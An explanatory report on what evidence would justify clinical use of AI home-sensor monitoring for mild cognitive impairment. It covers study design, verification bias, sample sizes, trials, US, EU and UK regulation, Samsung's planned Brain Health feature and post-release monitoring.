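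Clinics may not adopt home monitoring even if it performs well. Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) reports that hundreds of papers have shown AI can help diagnose or predict dementia from brain scans, yet memory clinics use very few of these tools. Clinics already order the scans, whereas home monitoring would require them to install equipment and wait weeks or months. To justify that effort, monitoring would have to be sufficiently more accurate than a one-minute test and a questionnaire, which a doctor can use on the day the patient comes in.

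## What evidence would justify clinical use?

Good accuracy alone would not justify clinical use. The developers would first have to specify what the system is for, then show that the sensors measure what they are supposed to measure, that the system is accurate in new people, and that using it benefits patients. They would also have to keep checking it after release. The order matters because a trial cannot make up for sensors that record the wrong thing, and accuracy in one group of people may not carry over to another.

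### One stated use

The intended use of a triage system might be stated like this (invented) example: "In people aged 65 or over whom a general practitioner has referred to a memory clinic, 60 days of data from motion, door and bed sensors identify those the clinic should assess first." This statement specifies the population, data, user and decision. This use also limits the harm from errors, because the clinic still assesses the people the system misses, only later. If the company sold the same system to healthy 65-year-olds, a person it missed might not see a doctor for years, and results from the clinic would not show how well the system worked in healthy people.

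Even AI tools that read brain scans have lacked agreed requirements for use in memory clinics. Dementia Researcher reports that a team found 18 published guidelines and 12 policy or legal frameworks on AI in healthcare, of which five applied to brain imaging and none to the specific needs of memory clinics. In October 2026 the team published eight statements, agreed by a panel of clinicians, researchers and people from industry, on what the tools are for and how developers should test them. Home monitoring is at an earlier stage, because clinics know what they want from a brain scan but have not yet settled what they want from monitoring data.

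### Do the sensors measure the right thing?

The usual scheme for testing digital measurements is the V3 framework, which Jennifer Goldsack and colleagues published in 2020. It has three steps. Verification tests the hardware, usually on a bench. Analytical validation tests whether software turns the raw signal into a correct measurement of the person. Clinical validation tests whether that measurement reflects the condition of interest in the people the system is meant for. The table applies the steps to two markers from earlier studies.

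| | Weekly walking speed | Going out without keys |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Each ceiling sensor fires when someone passes and records the right time | The receiver detects whether the tagged keys are in the home |
| Analytical validation | The computed speed matches a gait mat | The recorded lapses match a diary kept by the resident or a relative |
| Clinical validation | Speed or its variability differs between people with and without MCI | People with MCI have more lapses |

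The Oregon researchers carried out the second step for walking speed by comparing their ceiling sensors with a gait mat. The Singapore feasibility study went straight to the third step with its tagged keys, and recorded healthy people as forgetting them 21 times a month. A diary would probably have exposed the error within two weeks. Without one, the comparison between people with and without MCI could not show anything about forgetfulness.

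Analytical validation is harder for a program that detects changes in routine, such as the one in the Milan homes, because nobody knows the true date of most changes. Researchers could ask relatives to log holidays, illnesses and new habits for a year without showing them the program's output, then count how many of the logged changes it found and how many it reported that were not in the log. They would also need to repeat the work in shared homes, because a walking speed that is accurate for a woman living alone may become an average of two people's speeds once her husband comes home from hospital.

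### The people in the accuracy study

A convincing accuracy study would enrol patients consecutively, regardless of their other health problems. For the triage system above, that means inviting every eligible patient referred to several memory clinics over a year. Earlier studies have mostly been more selective. Matias and colleagues found that being able to walk and manage daily activities independently was among the most common requirements for taking part, and that most exclusions concerned health problems or past events such as a stroke. An accuracy study has to include people with depression, frailty, arthritis or a partner at home because memory clinics will see them too.

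Before the first patient joined, the team would finalise the sensors and their positions, how every marker is calculated, how missing data are handled, the model's weights and the alert threshold. If researchers choose the threshold afterwards, they can pick the one that happens to suit their participants, and the reported accuracy will be too high. They should publish the threshold and the analysis plan in advance so that outsiders can check that neither changed.

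Clinicians would assess each patient during the same weeks as the monitoring, or shortly afterwards, so that both cover the patient in the same state. A panel would then agree on a diagnosis from the clinical findings. Neither the clinicians nor the panel would see the sensor data, and the engineers running the system would not learn the diagnosis until they had handed over its output. The panel would review the patients again after a year or two, since some diagnoses of MCI do not last.

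Some patients will unplug the mat or leave the watch in a drawer, and the researchers have to decide beforehand how to count them. Suppose 200 patients have MCI, the system gives no result for 20 of them, and it flags 153 of the remaining 180. Sensitivity is 85% if the researchers leave out the 20 and 76.5% if they count them as missed. The study should report both figures, because a clinic using the system to choose whom to see first would get a sensitivity closer to the second.

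A validation study needs several sites because clinics differ in their patients, the patients' homes and how they diagnose MCI. If accuracy is high at four clinics and poor at a fifth, an average would hide a problem that other clinics might also have. The researchers should publish results for each site, and for groups such as people living alone, couples, people with depression and people from different ethnic backgrounds.

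### Why unflagged people need a full assessment

A study that assesses only the people the system flags cannot measure the system's sensitivity. This design saves money, because a full assessment takes hours and most unflagged people are well. But the study cannot find the people with MCI whom the system missed, so the calculated sensitivity will be 100% however poor the system is.

Assessing a few unflagged people makes the error less obvious but does not remove it. The hypothetical study below has 2,000 participants, 200 of whom have MCI. The system's true sensitivity is 60% and its true specificity is 90%. The researchers assess everyone it flags and a random tenth of the rest.

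| | MCI | No MCI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all assessed | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged, assessed | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Not flagged, not assessed | 72 | 1,458 | 1,530 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

If the researchers use only the people they assessed, sensitivity appears to be 94% (120 of 128) and specificity 47% (162 of 342). This sensitivity is far too high and the specificity far too low, because flagged people are heavily over-represented among those assessed.

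If the researchers drew the tenth at random, they can correct the figures by counting each assessed person as ten. The 8 missed cases become 80 and the 162 healthy people become 1,620, which restores the true sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90%. But the sensitivity estimate then depends on a handful of people. If chance had put 5 people with MCI in the sample instead of 8, it would have been 71%, and with 12 it would have been 50%. Assessing a larger share of the unflagged group narrows this range, and assessing all of them removes this uncertainty.

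The correction fails if unflagged people decide for themselves whether to be assessed, because those who ask for an assessment are more likely to be worried about their memory, and therefore more likely to have MCI, than those who do not. Medical records cannot replace these assessments, because doctors record only a small fraction of MCI.

Random sampling also helps to keep the clinicians blind to the system's results. If only flagged people came for assessment, the clinicians would know that the system had flagged every patient they saw.

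### How many people a study needs

The size of an accuracy study depends mainly on how many affected people it includes. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or 196 people with MCI. If 10% of participants have MCI, the study needs 1,960 participants. If a fifth of them drop out or produce no usable data, it has to enrol 2,450.

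A clinic study can be much smaller because more of its patients have MCI. If 45% had it, 436 participants would include 196 with MCI and 240 without. Those 240 would be enough to estimate a specificity of 92% to within about 3.4 points. Triage in memory clinics is therefore the use that can be tested properly with the fewest participants.

The margin of error is wider in subgroups. If one in five of the 196 people with MCI also had depression, the sensitivity estimate for those 39 would have a margin of about 11 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would require 196 people with both conditions, about 157 more than the study would have. Researchers can't recruit that many people for every subgroup, so they should decide in advance which subgroups matter most for safety and recruit extra people in those.

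Differences between clinics also increase the number of people needed. Suppose the 196 people come from seven clinics, 28 from each, and differences between clinics account for 2% of the variation in whether the system detects someone. The study would then need 1 + (28 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.54 times as many people with MCI, or about 300.

Predicting who will develop MCI is harder because researchers have to wait for cases to occur. If 2% of healthy participants developed it each year, observing 196 new cases would require 9,800 people in a one-year study or about 3,300 in a three-year study, before allowing for dropout. But Moon and colleagues, planning the Singapore study, expect 30% of their participants to develop MCI or dementia within three years, which would reduce the number needed to about 650.

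Moon and colleagues plan to enrol only 200 participants and expect 60 or more new cases. Their calculation gives a margin of 5 points with 85% confidence, but this appears to apply to the share of participants who develop a condition, not to the model's accuracy. With 60 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Some participants already have MCI at the start, so they cannot become new cases of it. The study can still show which markers change before a diagnosis, but it is too small to establish what share of future cases a clinic would catch.

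Recruiting thousands of people is possible. *Smartwatch- and smartphone-based remote assessment of brain health* describes Intuition, a study that enrolled 23,004 American adults and planned to collect two years of data from their iPhones and Apple Watches, partly to classify MCI. Participants also took cognitive tests on the devices, so the study was not purely passive. Clinical assessment is the bottleneck. If each full assessment took four hours, assessing 1,960 participants would take 7,840 hours, or more than four years' work for one full-time clinician.

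### From accuracy to benefit

An accurate system can still leave patients no better off. A flag helps only if somebody acts on it, the patient agrees to an assessment, the assessment reaches the right diagnosis and something useful follows. Some patients are lost at each step. In the Indiana screening trial, two-thirds of those who screened positive refused further assessment. A randomised trial measures the effect of the whole process.

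In a suitable trial of the triage system, every patient would have the sensors installed at home. The system would calculate a result for each patient, but the clinic would see the results for only half of them, chosen at random. It would see the remaining patients in its usual order. This design separates the effect of showing the clinic the results from the effect of having sensors in the home, which can reassure people or make them change their habits. In both groups, the system would still raise the alarm if, for example, nobody had moved for many hours.

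Hiding the results also lets the researchers compare people in the hidden group whom the system would have flagged with people in the other group whom it did flag. Any distress caused by the flag should show up in that comparison, whereas an average over everyone would dilute it. If 15% of the flagged people in the hidden group had high anxiety scores, the researchers would need about 250 flagged people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. With the accuracy reported by the October 2025 smart-home study, that means about 1,300 participants in a clinic where 45% have MCI, and about 3,400 in a population where 10% do.

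The trial should measure at least four outcomes:

- The time to a correct diagnosis, meaning one that the expert panel later confirms. Counting every diagnosis would reward a system that made doctors label more people, rightly or wrongly.
- The number of people sent for tests or specialist appointments who turn out to have no cognitive condition.
- Distress among patients and relatives, soon after the result and again a year later.
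- The care that follows, such as treatment of a reversible cause, a review of medication, support for the carer, or help with finances and legal documents.

Time to diagnosis is the easiest outcome to improve, but also the easiest to misread. If the system brings a diagnosis forward by eight months but the patient receives the same care at the same time as they would have otherwise, the only certain effect is that they live with the diagnosis for eight months longer. A positive result would be earlier diagnosis and better care without a large increase in needless referrals.

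A third group could have a one-minute memory test and a questionnaire for a relative instead of sensors. The researchers should also record the time staff spend installing equipment, replacing batteries and answering alerts, because staff would otherwise spend that time on other patients.

### The standard for blood tests

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are a useful comparison because they already have published performance thresholds. The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 clinical guideline, which covers patients with measurable cognitive impairment in specialist care, accepts a blood test for triage if its sensitivity is at least 90% and its specificity is at least 75%. A positive result then needs confirmation by a PET scan or spinal fluid test. A blood test can replace those tests only if its sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%.

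Suppose 1,000 patients in specialist care take the test and half of them have Alzheimer's changes in the brain. If the test just meets the guideline's minimum accuracy for triage, it misses 50 people and wrongly flags 125. If it just meets the minimum for replacing a scan, it also misses 50 but wrongly flags only 50. The guideline allows more false alarms in triage because another test will catch them. It allows no more misses because a negative result may end the investigation.

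These thresholds do not apply directly to home sensors, because the blood tests detect amyloid and the sensors would detect impairment. They are still a rough guide, and the October 2025 network's sensitivity of 77% is well below 90%. Moon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 84% sensitivity for detecting MCI with sensors and other digital markers, which is also too low. Developers could lower the alert threshold to catch more people, but they would have to show that specificity stayed acceptable.

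Monitoring would add little as a first filter for the blood test. If the sensors flagged 77% of people with MCI caused by Alzheimer's disease, and the blood test detected 90% of those, the two steps together would find only 69%, assuming independent errors. The guideline also requires evidence of cognitive impairment before the blood test, and a clinician can obtain that in one appointment.

The stronger case for sensors is that they can record what a blood test for tau or amyloid can't, such as whether a patient still cooks, how often she gets up at night or whether her routine began to break down last spring. A clinic could use this information to judge how far the disease affects her life and, later, whether treatment has slowed the decline. Researchers could test whether the sensor data helps by showing it to clinicians only after the blood result and the usual assessment.

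### Reporting standards

Studies would be easier to check if researchers followed reporting guidelines. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI systems. Researchers who follow it report where the data came from, how they divided the data for training and testing, which version of the system they tested, how they set the threshold, and what happened to participants with missing or unclear results. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Its 27-item checklist also covers fairness between groups, patient involvement, and access to the data and code.

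Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a finished study is trustworthy. They examine the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In a home-monitoring study, they would check for healthy volunteers recruited from a different source than the patients, predictors that could not be calculated in a real home, diagnoses made by clinicians who had seen the sensor data, and weeks of data from the same person in both the training and test sets.

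For the October 2025 smart-home study and the Singapore network, the most important missing detail is how the data were split, which a sentence in a completed STARD-AI checklist should be enough to report. Other omissions are common. Matias and colleagues found that studies seldom reported criteria for data quality and that fewer than 5% shared their datasets publicly, so outsiders can rarely rerun an analysis.

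Complete reporting doesn't make a study sound. A team could follow every item on a reporting checklist, state that it randomly split weeks of data from the same people between the training and test sets, and still publish an inflated accuracy figure, although readers would at least be able to discount it.

### The maker's claim and US regulation

Whether a regulator examines this evidence depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and is unrelated to any disease, is not a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chooses not to enforce its rules on some other low-risk wellness products.

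On 6 January 2026 the FDA widened the scope for wearables. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out the conditions for a product that uses non-invasive sensing to estimate quantities such as heart rate variability or blood pressure. It must be low risk and have a wellness purpose. Its maker must not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease, or to substitute for an authorised device. It must not prompt or guide a specific clinical action, and it may display values that mimic clinical ones only if the maker has validated them.

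In July 2025 the FDA sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the new policy as a step back from that position. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the agency had treated some measurements as inherently medical because they are closely linked to a disease, and now looks at the claim a maker attaches to them. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) concludes that many products collecting sensitive body data will escape review if their makers avoid explicit medical claims.

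The same door and step data could therefore be classified either way, as the table shows. These classifications are likely outcomes, not official decisions.

| Message to the family | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Your mother walked less this week than usual." | Wellness product, if low risk and sold without a disease claim |
| "Your mother's routine has changed. People with early dementia show similar changes, so she should see a doctor." | Probably a medical device, because it names a disease and prompts clinical action |
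| "Your mother probably has mild cognitive impairment." | Medical device |

A disclaimer such as "this is not a diagnosis" would probably not move the middle message into the first row, because its purpose is still to detect a disease. But a company could drop the word "dementia" from the message and advertise the product with pictures of forgetful parents. Families would then infer dementia themselves, and no regulator would have checked how often that inference was right. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the new guidance does not specifically address AI products, which leaves makers and buyers unsure how some of them are classified.

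Abram's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the FDA withdrew a separate document on the same day, its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. That guidance had set out three kinds of evidence much like the V3 steps. Makers of medical devices must still satisfy the FDA that their products are safe and effective, but they no longer have this guidance on how to do so for software.

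A home system that claims to detect dementia would also have no obvious older product to use as a precedent. The closest US category covers computerised cognitive tests, which patients take deliberately. The regulation limits those devices to indicating a person's current level of cognitive function and excludes diagnosis. Families and clinics offered an "authorised" home system should check its official intended use, because authorisation to measure heart rate, track sleep or detect falls does not cover inferring dementia.

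### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU also decides whether software is a medical device by the purpose its maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. Its 2017 medical device regulation excludes software meant for lifestyle and wellbeing. But it covers software meant for the prediction and prognosis of disease as well as diagnosis, so a company could not avoid the regulation by claiming only to forecast dementia. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to review the evidence before the maker can sell it.

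Medical software that needs this independent review will also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

Great Britain still uses older rules that put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify it themselves. The government has planned to move more of it into classes that need outside review. Until that happens, a system that infers MCI from movement could reach the market with less scrutiny in Britain than in the EU, and registration with the British regulator would be weak evidence that it works. The National Health Service would then need the kind of trial described above to decide whether the system is worth paying for.

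### Samsung's Brain Health

Samsung's plans show how these distinctions apply to a consumer product. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Samsung said it was expanding its work on dementia detection "through research partnerships" and described wearables that register subtle changes in mobility, speech and engagement (Samsung, 2026). In a footnote, the company warned that the announcement covered products not yet on sale and that plans could change. A few days later, Samsung's *A Care Companion for Family Health and Safety* (2026) showed a demonstration of a Samsung Health app feature for detecting cognitive decline.

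Android Authority's *Samsung says Galaxy wearables will soon help detect early signs of dementia* (2026) reports that the devices would look for slurred speech when someone talks to the voice assistant, slower movement, and changes in how people use connected appliances. Samsung intended the feature to give families an early warning that would help them decide when to seek medical care, not diagnose dementia. It promised a beta version in selected markets but gave no date. Elektroniknet's *Healthcare at CES 2026*, which calls the feature Brain Health, adds that Samsung was working with medical institutions in South Korea and elsewhere to test whether walking, voice and sleep patterns correlate with established dementia scores.

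The published evidence is limited. Samsung (2025) announced two studies presented at an engineering conference in Copenhagen, one of typing on a phone keyboard and one of walking patterns measured by phones and watches. The company said that both methods performed comparably to hospital screening tests for dementia, but that the technology needed further validation. The announcement gave no sensitivity, specificity or number of participants. Neither study tested the combination of speech, movement and appliance use that the company later described. Matching a screening test is also a modest standard for early detection, because brief tests miss many people with mild impairment.

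A newer, larger study by Samsung and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) aims to enrol 1,000 adults, 200 from each decade of age between 40 and 89, who will wear a Galaxy Watch for a year (Samsung, 2026). Researchers will look for watch measurements that correlate with performance on digital cognitive tests. Joaquin Anguera, one of the study's leaders, says in Diagnostics World News' *Samsung, UCSF Study Smartwatch Data as Potential Biomarkers of Cognitive Health* (2026) that proving the value of such markers will take rigorous long-term research.

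The study can show which measurements deserve further work, but its announced design cannot validate a dementia warning. It will mainly compare the measurements with scores on tablet tests, including a game that measures attention, working memory and goal management. The published plans mention no clinical diagnosis. Moon and colleagues give a range of 6–20% for the prevalence of MCI at ages 60 to 89. At those rates, the study's 600 participants in that age range would include 36 to 120 people with MCI, fewer than the 196 needed for a precise estimate. People with failing memory may also be less likely to sign up for a year of remote tasks.

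The researchers also randomly assign participants to cognitive training games or a control group. The same UCSF centre developed the games and the tests, so playing the games might improve test scores without any wider change in thinking. Analysing the watch data from the control group alone would reduce this problem, but would halve the sample if the groups are the same size.

Samsung does not appear to have released the dementia feature. Kwon's report on the Galaxy Watch9 launch (2026, in Korean) lists functions for vital signs, heart health, fitness and sleep apnoea, but none for cognition. In September, Hwang (2026, in Korean) reported that people can let relatives see their steps, sleep and medication records in Samsung Health. A daughter who notices that her father is moving much less than usual can then ring him, which is the simplest form of the general alert and involves no claim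 about dementia.

Samsung has already taken a feature that names a condition through regulatory review. Hwang (2026, in Korean) reported in October that the FDA authorised an improved version of the company's sleep apnoea feature in July, and that the South Korean regulator then did the same. The feature sorts the frequency of breathing disturbances into three levels and needs two recordings of at least five hours within ten days. It is much easier to validate than a warning of future dementia, because researchers can compare a night's watch data with a laboratory sleep study from the same night. Finding out whether a dementia warning was correct may take years.

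If Brain Health were released, its regulatory status would probably be unclear. Samsung states that its Health features are for wellness only, not for diagnosis or treatment, but a warning about signs of dementia that sends people to a doctor seems to fail at least one of the FDA's conditions for wellness products. Calling the feature an early warning would not reduce its false alarms.

### After release

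Even a well-validated system can become less accurate. The maker may replace a motion detector with a cheaper model, or an update may change how a watch counts steps. Users may become older or frailer than the people in the validation study. Their habits may also change; for example, someone who starts having meals delivered will use the fridge and stove less.

Makers can watch for sudden changes by counting flags. At a base rate of 10%, the October 2025 network would flag about 149 of every 1,000 people, and the number would usually vary by chance between 127 and 171. A rise to 220 after a software update would clearly mean something was wrong. But a serious fault can leave the count within the normal range. If sensitivity fell from 77% to 60%, the system would still flag 132 people, but 40 people with MCI would go unflagged instead of 23.

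Finding such a fault requires regularly assessing a large random sample of unflagged people. Among 200 unflagged people, clinicians would expect to find about five with MCI if the system were working normally and about nine if its sensitivity had fallen to 60%. Chance could easily account for that difference, so makers would have to pool samples from many clinics.

If developers retrain the model after the accuracy study, the study no longer describes the version in use. They could test each new version on stored data from the original study, but after several rounds they would be tuning the model to those participants. Testing on new participants every few years would prevent this. In the US, developers can include a plan in their original application that states what they may change and how they will test it. They can then update the device within those limits without applying again.

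Regulators also collect reports of harm. The EU requires makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale, and Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. These schemes work best for failures that people notice, such as a battery that overheats. If a system falsely reassures a family, they can't report the error because they don't know about it.
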